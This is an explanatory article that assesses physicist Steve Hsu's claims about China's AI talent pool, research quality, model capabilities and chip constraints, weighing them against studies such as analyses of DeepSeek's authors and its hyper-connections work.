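# Steve Hsu on China's AI capabilities, talent and research

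## Who is Steve Hsu, and what does he claim about Chinese AI?

Steve Hsu is an American theoretical physicist and startup founder who writes and broadcasts about the technological rivalry between the United States and China. He is a professor at Michigan State University, where he works on black holes and quantum information, and he hosts the podcast Manifold. Much of his recent commentary is about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that China has an exceptional supply of technical talent, that its AI research is reaching the frontier, that its companies nearly keep pace with American ones with far less money and computing power, and that most people in the West have not noticed.

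Hsu studied at Caltech and Berkeley and held posts at Yale and the University of Oregon before Michigan State recruited him as its vice-president for research. He held that job from 2012 to 2020, according to the genetics writer Razib Khan in *Steve Hsu: China's Inevitable Rise* (2025). Hsu told the political writer Richard Hanania in an interview, *The Future of Humanity Is IVF Babies and Chinese Domination* (2022), that he oversaw about $700 million a year in research spending. After leaving that job, he went back to teaching physics, with a second appointment in a department of computational science that covers machine learning.

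This background equips him to read technical papers and assess a university's research, but it does not make him an insider at the companies he discusses. His biography lists no post at a lab that builds leading AI models. He is also not a China scholar. His father studied at a wartime university in Yunnan, and Hsu has visited China since the early 1990s, but he admitted in *Letter from Beijing 2* (Hsu, 2026) that he finds Chinese characters very hard to memorise.

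Hsu has several business interests related to the subject. He is a founder of SuperFocus, a startup that builds AI products for companies using other firms' models. In January 2025, SuperFocus was testing whether models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek could replace the OpenAI model it then used, so good, cheap Chinese models would lower its costs. Having to choose a model also gives him a reason to judge it soberly. He advises venture capital and other investment firms too, but his biography does not name them, and listeners cannot tell whether any hold Chinese shares. On Manifold, he advertises for Mechanize, a startup run by his friends that sells training environments to the top AI labs.

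### The labs and the basic terms

The AI in question is mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A company first trains a model, at great expense, and then runs it for users. Both steps need computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips called GPUs. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after of these chips. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so Chinese labs use older or weaker Nvidia chips, hardware they rent abroad, or domestic substitutes such as Huawei's Ascend line.

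A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and express China's position as a capability gap, meaning how many months or years the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones.

Many Chinese labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies Hsu mentions most often, keep their leading models closed. The difference matters commercially because an American firm worried about sending its data to China can run a DeepSeek model on American servers without sending anything back to DeepSeek.

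Five Chinese companies recur in Hsu's recordings.

| Company | Main models | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1, V4 | A lab in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative trading fund |
| Alibaba | Qwen | A large internet and e-commerce company |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | A startup in Beijing |
| Z.ai | GLM | A startup with a Tsinghua University professor among its founders |
| ByteDance | Doubao | The parent company of TikTok |

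These Chinese AI companies differ in ways that matter for Hsu's argument. Alibaba and ByteDance have plenty of money, while Moonshot and Z.ai have to raise it from investors. Hsu estimates that DeepSeek had only about 200 staff when it became famous. The Chinese government had not treated it as one of its handful of national champions in AI.

### Visits and statements, 2004 to 2026

Hsu has written the blog Information Processing since 2004, and he also publishes on Substack and posts on X. In a February 2022 interview with Hanania, he described a forecast he had made more than twenty years earlier about China's economic growth and what it would mean for American security, and said his projections had "largely been correct". This was his own assessment, and the interview does not go through the projections one by one. His argument included AI by 2021, when he posted figures on where leading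 AI researchers had studied and worked, and predicted that China's share would rise.

In autumn 2024 Hsu spent three weeks in China, his first visit in five years. He gave physics seminars in Shanghai and Beijing and met investors and technology executives. In *Letter from Shanghai*, Hsu (2024) reported at the end of the trip that the people he had met had a "quiet confidence" about AI and chips. Much of what they told him was confidential, so he did not share most of the evidence for this conclusion with his listeners.

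DeepSeek brought the subject to a much wider public in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. In *US-PRC Tech War*, released on 30 January, Hsu (2025) discussed R1 with TP Huang, an AI engineer who follows Chinese technology closely. He returned to the subject on 24 April in a joint episode with another podcast, *Seeking Truth From Facts* (2025). Later that year he discussed the older question of whether China innovates or merely copies in interviews with Khan and, in *Steve Hsu on China's Tech Frontiers*, with the podcast Multipolarity (2025).

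Hsu gives most of his recent views in three recordings from 2026. After two months in the San Francisco Bay Area at the start of the year, he went to Shenzhen and talked with Taylor Ogan, an American whose fund invests in Chinese technology companies. Hsu first saw the city in the early 1990s, when its streets were mud, and went there often around 2010 while working with the Chinese genomics company BGI.

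Hsu made the second recording, *Letter from Beijing 2*, at Tsinghua, which is generally regarded as China's best university. His guests were three Americans there: Gabriel, an undergraduate in computer science; Justin, a doctoral student in AI; and Alex, a professor of AI. Hsu then recorded *State of AI, Summer 2026* (Hsu, 2026) in a Taipei hotel, speaking alone for about fifty minutes. Only part of that episode is about China.

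### The four claims

Four claims recur in these recordings, though Hsu doesn't list them himself. He holds some more firmly than others, and much of the support for them comes from his guests. The claim about talent comes first because he uses it to explain the other three.

Hsu told Hanania in 2022 that China had "a tremendous human capital base", meaning its supply of people able to do advanced technical work. He said without hedging that the average Tsinghua student was at roughly a "one in a thousand" level of talent and that world-class younger researchers had begun to stay in China. He also thinks talent explains why DeepSeek achieved so much with so few resources. In reply to a common American explanation, that a chip shortage had forced the company to be clever, Hsu said many teams under the same pressure would have failed because the work was "extremely G loaded" (g is psychologists'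 symbol for general intelligence).

Justin, not Hsu, made some of the boldest statements about talent in the Tsinghua episode. He called Tsinghua's undergraduates the best in the world and estimated how many graduates of the Yao Class, the university's most selective computer science programme, now stay in China. Hsu said that everyone who wrote an early DeepSeek paper had trained entirely in China, but he hedged the claim with "I think" and "or something like that". He offers no head-count of his own for the two countries. He infers the size of China's talent pool from a system he describes as selecting very hard from a very large population.

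Hsu's direct knowledge of Chinese research is in physics. After his 2024 seminars, he said that a reasonably good Chinese university now had many groups working at the frontier, not far behind those at MIT or Caltech. He said the same of engineering and the applied sciences. He also relayed Chinese professors' complaint that rigid, metrics-driven careers hold back the most original fundamental work.

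Hsu relies on published papers for AI, above all those from DeepSeek, whose researchers he calls "rather brilliant". In the summer 2026 episode he said that he usually takes his technical examples from Chinese labs because they are the only ones that still publish their results. That is a fair reason, but it means he can assess the Chinese work and only guess at how the American work compares. His Tsinghua guests were more reserved. Justin said American research in AI theory was ahead "by quite a lot", and Alex thought that Tsinghua matched the best American universities among researchers in their twenties but had fewer people with decades of experience.

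Hsu claims that Chinese labs nearly keep up with American ones, but his later statements concede an American lead and put more weight on price. In January 2025, days after the release of R1, he said there was "kind of no gap" on benchmarks. By April he allowed for a gap of perhaps "six months or less". In summer 2026 he described Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as not quite as good as the best American models at writing software and carrying out long tasks, "but it's pretty close", and very cheap to run. He concludes that if software developers send much of their routine work to cheaper Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic may be worth a good deal less than the trillion-dollar valuations he had seen reported for their share offerings.

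His figures for "far less" measure different things. In January 2025, he said DeepSeek trained its models with "maybe one thirtieth" of the compute used by labs such as OpenAI. At Tsinghua, he said the total resources flowing into AI in China were one-tenth of those in the United States, but he cited no source. He blames both export controls and a smaller pool of investment. Hsu said several times that he did not know which of these constrains the richest Chinese companies.

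He also suspects that Chinese firms end up using many of the Nvidia chips sold to Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, either inside China or by remote access. This is in tension with the rest of his claim, because the more chips Chinese labs get this way, the less remarkable it is that they keep up.

Hsu's most frequent claim is that Westerners underrate all this, and it is the one for which he offers the least systematic evidence. In *Letter from Shanghai*, he called readers who rely on the English-language press "miscalibrated" about China. Two months later he said that senior people in Washington were missing the points he and Huang had just made about Chinese chips and compute, and that even people in Silicon Valley were not following them well enough. At Tsinghua he said that very few Americans understand what a Chinese university is like, how the country selects its talent, or what a very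 bright 22-year-old there wants to do next. These are his impressions; he talks to many people in both countries but cites no survey. In Shenzhen, Ogan went further and said that the worst offenders were Westerners who used to do business in China and still picture the country as it was then. Hsu agreed that their view is outdated.

After the 2024 trip, Hsu wrote that one could call him a China hawk, in the sense that he had considered competition between the US and China unavoidable for over a decade, but that he saw China more realistically than most hawks do. In *Letter from Shanghai* he ranked this competition as the most important human affair of the next twenty years. He predicts the competition more than he advocates it. He told Hanania that analysts who warn of a neglected peer competitor were "completely right", but also that a cold war with China would be "not a good thing for us".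 He considers the chip controls, which many hawks favour, a "stupid policy" because he thinks they pushed China's chip companies to work together and so sped up the industry they were meant to slow.

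## Does China have the talent advantage that Hsu describes?

Hsu argues that China has a talent advantage because it has a large population and exams that sort it. He learned much of what he reports about those exams from Gabriel and Justin, his student guests at Tsinghua.

### How China selects its students

Gabriel, who grew up in Hong Kong and took the International Baccalaureate, described to Hsu a series of exams that his classmates had taken but he had not. At about 15, Chinese pupils sit the zhongkao, the entrance exam for high school. Roughly half do not get into an academic high school and go to vocational schools instead. They do not sit the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, and have almost no way back into academic study.

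The rest sit the gaokao at about 18, and their score largely decides which university they enter. By Gabriel's rough figures, pupils in the top 5% of their province can enter a "211" university, and those in the top 1–2% can enter one of the thirty-odd "985" universities. 211 and 985 were government programmes that gave selected universities extra money. Tsinghua and Peking University take the highest scorers. Graduates with good enough grades go straight on to a master's or a doctorate, while others have to sit another national exam first.

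Science olympiads are another route into China's top universities. Zilan Qian describes them in *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, drawing on her years at top schools in Hangzhou. At least 400 pupils at her high school entered olympiad training, but fewer than 30 reached the national stage and fewer than five joined a national team. Winners of international competitions had guaranteed places at Peking or Tsinghua.

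Many of these medallists end up in the Yao Class, which Andrew Yao founded after a long career at American universities. Justin said it began with about 30 students and now has around 100, since Tsinghua merged separate tracks in theoretical computer science, quantum computing and AI. He said doctoral programmes expect applicants to have about three papers at top conferences, and that most Yao Class students publish more than that as undergraduates.

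Hsu's estimate that the average Tsinghua student is about one in a thousand is about right as a description of exam rank. Qian reports that Peking and Tsinghua together admitted 0.16% of candidates in Zhejiang province in 2022, or about one in 600. A student in the middle of that group would rank at roughly one in 1,250. Admission rates vary between provinces, but the candidates exclude the half of the age group that went to vocational school.

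But Hsu was talking about talent, and exam rank is an imperfect measure of it. Gabriel did well at school but wasn't near the top of Hong Kong, so according to a theory Hsu told him over lunch, he should have come last at Tsinghua. He ranks in the middle of his year. He thinks his classmates are brilliant, but that many are better prepared for tests than for anything else and some lack self-discipline. One student is weak evidence, but a very hard exam is bound to reward preparation as well as ability.

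### The arithmetic of the tail

In the mid-2000s, when today's students were born, China had about 16 million births a year and the United States about 4 million. If ability has the same distribution in both countries, 16,000 Chinese and 4,000 Americans in each year's cohort pass a one-in-a-thousand threshold. The four-to-one ratio is the same at any threshold. It will shrink as later cohorts grow up, because China had only about 9 million births in 2023, compared with 3.6 million in the United States.

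Hsu went further in an early blog post, where he assumed that test scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that Northeast Asians have a higher average than Europeans. A modest difference in averages has little effect near the middle of the curve but a large one in the tail. If the American threshold is *t* standard deviations above the American average, and the Chinese average is *d* standard deviations higher than the American one, then the share of Chinese people who pass is 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point.

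For a one-in-a-thousand threshold, *t* is 3.09. If *d* is 0.5, the threshold is only 2.59 standard deviations above the Chinese average, and nearly five people in a thousand exceed it. The table applies this calculation to the two birth cohorts.

| Assumed Chinese lead in average score | Chinese above the US one-in-a-thousand mark | Ratio to the 4,000 Americans | Ratio at the US one-in-a-million mark |
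|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 31,000 | 8 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 77,000 | 19 to 1 | 42 to 1 |

Hsu's figures imply that Northeast Asians have a lead of about half a standard deviation over Europeans. He set the threshold at four standard deviations above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and calculated that one in 4,000 Northeast Asians would pass it, compared with one in 33,000 Europeans. Applying these rates to whole populations gave about 300,000 people in China and 10,000 in the United States. He warned that extending the normal curve that far was "not necessarily reliable".

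The lead Hsu assumes is less well supported than the curve. The usual evidence for it comes from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, but from 2009 to 2018 the published results covered only a few rich coastal parts of mainland China. Shanghai took part alone in 2009 and 2012. Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong joined it in 2015, and Zhejiang replaced Guangdong in 2018. Between 2015 and 2018, the group's average mathematics score rose from 531 to 591. That rise is larger than the lead in Hsu's calculation, and Chinese teenagers cannot have become that much more able in three years. The scores depend too much on which provinces take part to represent the whole country.

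Such tests may also partly measure how much teaching pupils have had. Qian recalls classmates who attended six mathematics tutoring classes a week. Teaching and practice may well make people better at technical work, but a high average doesn't show that exceptional talent is more common. A school system could raise its average by helping its weakest pupils, without any change in the scores of its best.

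A commenter in an online forum quoted Hsu's calculation and added a forecast of their own. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, does not arrive within five to ten years, the commenter wrote, there is "a very good chance it comes from China". The commenter expected AGI sooner than that. Hsu was more equivocal at Tsinghua, where he suggested that a race to AGI might favour a country that lets investors pour money into a would-be monopoly, by which he meant the United States.

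Another participant in the forum objected that Japan's average scores are at least as high as China's. By the same calculation, Japan should have about 30,000 people above Hsu's bar, three times the American number, and it is also rich, stable and democratic. Yet it does not lead the world in AI. The objection does not affect the simple four-to-one count, and China's pool would still be ten times Japan's. But Japan's example shows that having many very able people is not enough without the companies and capital to employ them.

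The count of births also leaves out migration. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), against about 40,000 in the United States. Excluding international students from the American figure would raise the ratio from about two to one to more than three to one. Many of those students are Chinese, so the size of any Chinese advantage depends a good deal on where they go to work.

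### Chinese researchers in American labs

Hsu gives an impression rather than a figure for the share of researchers at the top American labs who are ethnic Chinese. After visiting Google DeepMind's researchers in California, he said that one hears "a lot of Mandarin" at all these labs and that the young Chinese people he met at DeepMind were training the company's core models.

The best available count supports Hsu's general point. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had been educated in China and 37% in the United States. In 2019, the figures were 27% and 31%, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

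"Top" here means having a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. "China-educated" means having a first degree from a Chinese university, so the count leaves out Chinese Americans and, as Qian points out, people who grew up in China but went to college in America. The share of ethnic Chinese researchers must therefore be higher than 38%, by an unknown amount. The sample also mixes professors with company staff and misses engineers who build frontier models but publish nothing, so we can't use it to determine who works at OpenAI or Anthropic.

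More recent evidence is thinner. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a report from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, says that OpenAI, Google and Meta have many Chinese employees working on AI but gives no numbers. In the same report, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated the Chinese contribution at a quarter to a third of American AI research.

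These figures support Hsu's high opinion of Chinese talent, but they weaken the inference that all of it benefits China, because much of it works for China's competitors.

### Who stays and who leaves

Justin told Hsu that all the early Yao Class graduates went to the United States for further study or work, that 90–100% still did so before the Covid pandemic, and that 50–60% do now. He is a doctoral student in another department and was estimating from what he had seen. The class has grown, so even at the lower rate it may send more people to America each year than it did at the start. He said the ideal career in Chinese eyes is still a Tsinghua degree followed by a doctorate at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley, and preferably a job in America after that.

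Researchers already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 China-educated researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, so even a few departures can matter a lot.

This finding is compatible with Justin's, because he was talking about new graduates. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that fewer Chinese researchers now come to America. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, China-educated researchers rose from 29% to nearly half of the authors sampled. The share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. These numbers match Hsu's 2021 prediction that China's share would grow.

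Changes since 2022 are harder to measure. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70% of the AI researchers in the student's circle stay in the United States and 30% go back. Tighter American visa rules push people to leave, and companies such as ByteDance recruit returnees at American conferences. Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, left to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent.

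Hsu treats the question as open. He has said that China would still have a potentially "overwhelming" advantage in human capital if it lost only a tenth of its best people, but that the situation would be different if it lost half. Justin estimates that the country's most selective class still loses closer to half, though some of those who leave will return.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

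Hsu told his Tsinghua guests that, as far as he remembered, everyone credited on an early DeepSeek paper had trained entirely in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston could review 211 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found institutional affiliations for 201.

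Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had never had an affiliation outside China. Another 49 (24%) had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, in most cases for a single year, and the other 41 had foreign affiliations only in other countries. Hsu's claim about all of the authors is therefore true of just over half.

Zegart and Johnston first wrote that 98% of the authors (197 of 201) had held a Chinese affiliation at some point. About two weeks later, their brief *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) gave 89%. One of the original charts has 222 authors, and 197 is 89% of 222, so the brief probably included authors with unknown affiliations in the total. The 98% figure is more meaningful.

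In June 2026 the two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. By then DeepSeek had seven main papers and 356 credited authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers, almost the same share as before. But only ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers were in this group. The 80 authors with American ties were also the most cited. Foreign experience seems to have mattered more among DeepSeek's core researchers than the overall share suggests.

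These figures may overstate the foreign links, because catalogues like OpenAlex can merge the records of people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston list Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved between China and America several times, but public accounts place the founder in China throughout his career. They also list current posts at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company, where DeepSeek staff are unlikely to work. The true domestic share may well be above 55%, though such errors would have to be very common to bring it close to what Hsu describes.

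### Waste, credentials and originality

Qian accepts that China produces excellent AI researchers and can keep doing so until its population shrinks drastically, but she objects to how much talent the method wastes. She calls it a "human sea attack" because so many talented children enter that the country can lose most of them and still have outstanding people at the top. Pupils who drop out of olympiad training late have fallen too far behind in ordinary schoolwork to do well in the gaokao. She also cites a 2021 study that found that STEM students outside China's elite universities gained almost no academic skills in four years, although they had started well ahead of their peers in India and Russia.

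In his arithmetic, Hsu treats everyone above a threshold as available. But if Qian is right, China has fewer usable researchers than its test scores at 18 would suggest, because it neglects many people just below the top.

She also describes a classmate with self-harm scars on her arm and a teacher who told her of one or two student suicides in the city every semester. According to official Chinese figures, the suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24 rose between 2017 and 2021, to just over three per 100,000. One reader of her essay replied that the American rate for that age group is about four times as high, so the national figures alone cannot establish that exam pressure is to blame. Qian would presumably reply that schools and officials conceal cases, which she documents.

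Hsu's guests made a milder complaint, about credentials. Gabriel said his classmates worried from their first year about ranking in the top 60%, the cut-off for a master's place, and that many computer science students saw the degree itself as the goal. Justin said students who could already start a company stay on for a doctorate, partly for the prestige and partly because an adviser's name attracts investors. Hsu expects this to fade. He recalled when an undergraduate degree from Harvard, MIT or Caltech convinced people that its holder was cleverer than most PhDs, and thought a Tsinghua degree might one day do the same.

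Alex, the Tsinghua professor, said that students who do badly in the gaokao can still publish good papers and reach a top doctoral programme. Hsu called this healthy and said he would be alarmed if the only way to the top were to meet every requirement perfectly. Justin said the best researcher in his lab had not been an undergraduate at Tsinghua or Peking. These second chances go to people who have already reached a university, so they do little for the half of all pupils who leave the academic track at 15.

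Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, doubts that exams on this scale are good for originality. In an October 2023 interview with Hsu, he traced the problem to the keju, the imperial civil service exam that began in the sixth century and rewarded candidates for memorising Confucian texts. Huang and his colleagues built a database of Chinese inventions and found that the rate of invention began to fall around the time the exam appeared, roughly a thousand years before the date usually given for China's decline. The pattern held when they gave extra weight to the hundred or so most important inventions. He argues that the keju narrowed the range of ideas and left the state without political or economic rivals.

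Huang conceded that this is a correlation and that printing, gunpowder and the compass all came after the exam. He thinks modern China has been able to innovate under an autocratic government partly because its scientists could work with freer universities abroad. As those ties weaken, he expects Chinese innovation to cost more and cover a narrower range.

Hsu replied that the modern exam is quite different, because students are "forced to learn lots of useful stuff" in science and mathematics, and that China has a lively market economy in which people with ideas can raise money. He agreed that losing foreign partners would slow down both China and the West. Huang answered that China was moving towards the Soviet model, even if it was still far from it, and that the direction of change matters more than the current level.

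Fifteen months after that conversation, DeepSeek released R1. More than half of the company's known authors had spent their whole careers in the system Huang criticised, which counts against any strong claim that it prevents first-rate research. But Huang had predicted higher costs and a narrower range, and one lab's success in one field does not refute that.

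## How good are China's AI research and models, and what limits them?

Hsu thinks world-class younger scientists now stay in China, a view he bases partly on physics. He very seldom met anyone of that standard from the older generation there, because people that good took jobs in America or Europe if they could. He thinks the tipping point will come when Chinese universities feel they can compete using only people trained in China. They still have some way to go. Alex, who is at Tsinghua, told Hsu that most of the professors his department hires did their doctorates abroad.

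Hsu compared China's position to that of American physics before the Second World War. The United States was already the top industrial power and had good experimentalists, but J. Robert Oppenheimer had to go to Europe to learn quantum mechanics. He returned, split his time between Berkeley and Caltech, and built the country's first mature school of theoretical physics. One generation later, the United States led the world. Hsu called this "a hundred percent analogous to the current situation".

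The comparison leaves out the many European physicists, including Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, who moved to America in the 1930s to escape fascism and contributed a lot to America's rise. China, by contrast, has mostly attracted back its own emigrants.

Hsu's guests agreed that theory is China's weak point. Justin said that Chinese students who want to do frontier theory have to go to the United States, and that those who stay do empirical or engineering research. He also cited a speech in which Shing-Tung Yau, a mathematician who runs a research centre at Tsinghua, said China was 40 years behind in mathematics. According to another remark in the same conversation, many Tsinghua students who could do pure theory prefer to train and test neural networks, which suggests that the gap is partly a matter of choice. This preference may be bad for Chinese mathematics, but it does little harm to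 Chinese AI models, because most progress in language models has come from experiment.

Robotics impressed Hsu most. After seeing students present their work at Tsinghua in early 2026, he called it "very world class" and described a tennis-playing robot that an academic group had built with a local company. He thought universities and companies worked together more closely there than in the US.

Conference papers are a broader but cruder measure. Reviewers reject most submissions, so the rise in China's share of NeurIPS authors between 2019 and 2022 must reflect a lot of competent work. But counting papers gives a small refinement the same weight as a discovery, and students who need papers to enter a doctoral programme have good reason to write small refinements. Paper counts also omit whatever companies keep secret, so when American labs stop publishing, China's share goes up even if its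 research hasn't improved.

### A worked example: hyper-connections

In his summer 2026 episode, Hsu explained DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections in detail. A language model passes information through a long stack of layers. He described hyper-connections as side channels that let a layer leave information for a much later one, without passing it through every layer in between. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed hyper-connections, but these made training unstable. DeepSeek then found a mathematical constraint that fixed this.

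The history is right, but ordinary models already have one such channel, called the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to a running signal instead of replacing it:

*x*(next) = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the signal and *F* is the layer's computation. The sum includes the original *x* unchanged, so later layers can still use it. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced this design in 2015.

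Hyper-connections widen the channel into several parallel streams, usually four, and let the model learn how to mix them:

*x*(next) = *Hx* + (the layer's output, shared out among the streams)

The matrix *H* holds the mixing weights. Each layer now multiplies the signal by its own *H*, so the signal's size depends on the product of all these matrices. If each one enlarges the signal slightly, the total growth is enormous.

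In *mHC*, the DeepSeek paper that introduced the fix, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed this in a model with 27 billion parameters. The training error jumped at around step 12,000, and the mixing matrices together could amplify a signal almost 3,000 times. They solved this by requiring every entry of *H* to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to 1. Mathematicians call such a matrix doubly stochastic.

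Hsu described a different rule, in which the squared norm of each row and column had to equal one. This means that the squares of the entries add up to 1, rather than the entries themselves. To see why this matters, suppose two streams carry the values 10 and 2, and every layer uses the same matrix.

| Rule | Rows of *H* | Streams after one layer | Growth of the average over 44 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
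| No constraint | (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) | 9.6 and 4.8 | About 3,000 times |
| DeepSeek's | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | 7.6 and 4.4 | None |
| Hsu's, taken literally | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 7.6 and 9.2 | About 2.7 million times |

Under DeepSeek's rule, each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The columns also add up to 1, so the total stays at 12. Multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another one, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The ban on negative entries is also necessary. In the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), every row and column adds up to 1, but the matrix turns the values 1 and −1 into 3 and −3.

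Hsu's version would work if the rows also had to be perpendicular to one another. The matrix would then rotate or reflect the signal without changing its length. A later paper, *oHC* (2026), proposes such rotations for four streams. Hsu, who was speaking from memory, got the formula wrong, but he was right that DeepSeek's constraint is geometric and that it worked.

DeepSeek's method meets its constraint only approximately. The software rescales the rows and columns in turn, using an algorithm from 1967, and stops after 20 rounds. Xie and colleagues found that the largest amplification fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6, where 1 would be perfect. In *mHC-lite* (2026), Yang and Gao object that the remaining error can build up in deeper networks. DeepSeek still included the method in its next main model, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes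 technical guides to language models, notes that both versions of V4 use four streams and the same 20 rounds.

The benefit was modest. In the 27-billion-parameter test, the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 53.1 for the ordinary design to 56.7 with plain hyper-connections and 57.6 with DeepSeek's version. Four-fifths of the gain came from ByteDance's idea. DeepSeek contributed the rest, made the idea stable enough to use in a large model, and kept the extra training time to 6.7%.

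This is good evidence against the view that Chinese labs only copy, since one Chinese company had the idea and another made it work. It is weaker evidence that they lead, because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows whether those companies had already solved the same problem. Hsu ranks the work below the most original science, describing it as a clever combination of ideas already in the literature.

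### Efficiency and the gap

Hsu claims in *US-PRC Tech War* that DeepSeek needed only a thirtieth of the compute its rivals used. This is hard to check because labs such as OpenAI do not publish how much compute they use.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. Meta reported about 31 million, roughly eleven times as many, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which came out five months earlier and which V3 generally matched or beat. Another comparison would give a different ratio, and Meta's design did not use compute particularly efficiently. DeepSeek's figure also covers only the final training of V3, not the earlier experiments or the further training that produced R1. DeepSeek was certainly efficient, but the factor of 30 remains unconfirmed.

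Hsu's other figure, that China puts a tenth as much into AI as the United States, has some support. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the US and $9 billion in China. But these figures leave out what companies spend from their own profits, so the ratio for total spending may be quite different. Alibaba alone promised in early 2025 to spend more than $50 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

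Chinese models nearly keep up on general benchmarks. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Hsu's April 2025 estimate of "six months or less" still looks about right.

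Both comparisons are between models that people can use, and leave out the stronger models that American labs keep to themselves and closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's. A gap measured in months can also mislead when progress speeds up, because three months then covers a larger difference in ability than before.

### Who uses the models

Hsu argues that a model that is slightly worse but much cheaper may still win customers. He bases this on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to the model they choose. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to Hsu, American models' token use was roughly flat for several months in 2026 while Chinese models' use grew fast, so Chinese models accounted for most of the growth.

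He cautioned that American models may cost five or ten times as much per token as Chinese ones, so they could still bring in far more money. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed to make switching between models easy. A large company that buys directly from Anthropic does not appear in the data.

Some use of Chinese models brings no money to China. Zixuan Li, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, told Hsu in 2025 that his company earned perhaps 5% or 10% of the revenue from services built on its GLM models. American firms that run these open-weight models for customers pay Z.ai nothing. Popularity abroad is therefore a poor way for a Chinese startup to fund its next model, though OpenAI and Anthropic still lose the sales.

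### Money, chips or products

A group of American researchers and writers visited Beijing in 2026 and reported that Chinese AI researchers wanted more Nvidia chips above all else. Several of the visitors concluded that the export controls were working. At Tsinghua, Hsu asked his guests whether this was fair, and whether the real shortage was of chips or of money to buy them.

One of the students said what limits a company depends on the company. Startups were short of money, while the large companies might be short of GPUs, although they still seemed to get a great many. Hsu then passed on an objection from TP Huang, who thought the visitors had mostly met startups. Alibaba and ByteDance have much more money, and Huang doubted that they lacked chips at all. The student had a lab mate at ByteDance who could get any GPU he wanted.

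A company may give a researcher every chip he asks for and still be unable to assemble enough for the largest training runs, so that anecdote is limited evidence about chip supply. The student had also once asked Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Z.ai, why the company did not use Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Tang said that it couldn't get any and trained on older H100s that it had stockpiled.

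Li's account to Hsu is the most useful, because he works in the industry and distinguishes between companies. He said Z.ai buys the chips it can afford. ByteDance and Alibaba have the money but "cannot do whatever they want". Their size does, however, give them legal options that a startup lacks. He said DeepSeek's position is closer to Z.ai's, because it bought its chips early and American officials now watch it closely. He also said the government does not give Z.ai money or customers, but makes sure DeepSeek does not have to worry about profits.

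Money and chips are overlapping constraints. Export controls make good chips scarce and therefore expensive for Chinese buyers, so when a startup complains that it lacks money, the controls are part of the reason.

Alex thought their products also held Chinese companies back. He said they are smaller than their American rivals and more afraid to build something before they know people will pay for it. He thought Alibaba's Qwen was about as good at coding as Anthropic's model, but people preferred Anthropic's because the company had been first to offer programmers a complete tool. He expected Chinese firms to catch up now that demand was proven. Hsu agreed, and said such fast following could compete away much of Anthropic's profit. But a company that always follows misses the period when profits, which pay for chips, are highest.

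### Can China get round the chip controls?

Hsu suspects that the export controls leak because Nvidia sells billions of dollars' worth of chips to Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, but he knows of nobody there who trains large models or runs them for customers on that scale. He thinks some of the chips reach Shanghai in suitcases and that data centres in Malaysia may serve ByteDance. He offered this as something for others to investigate.

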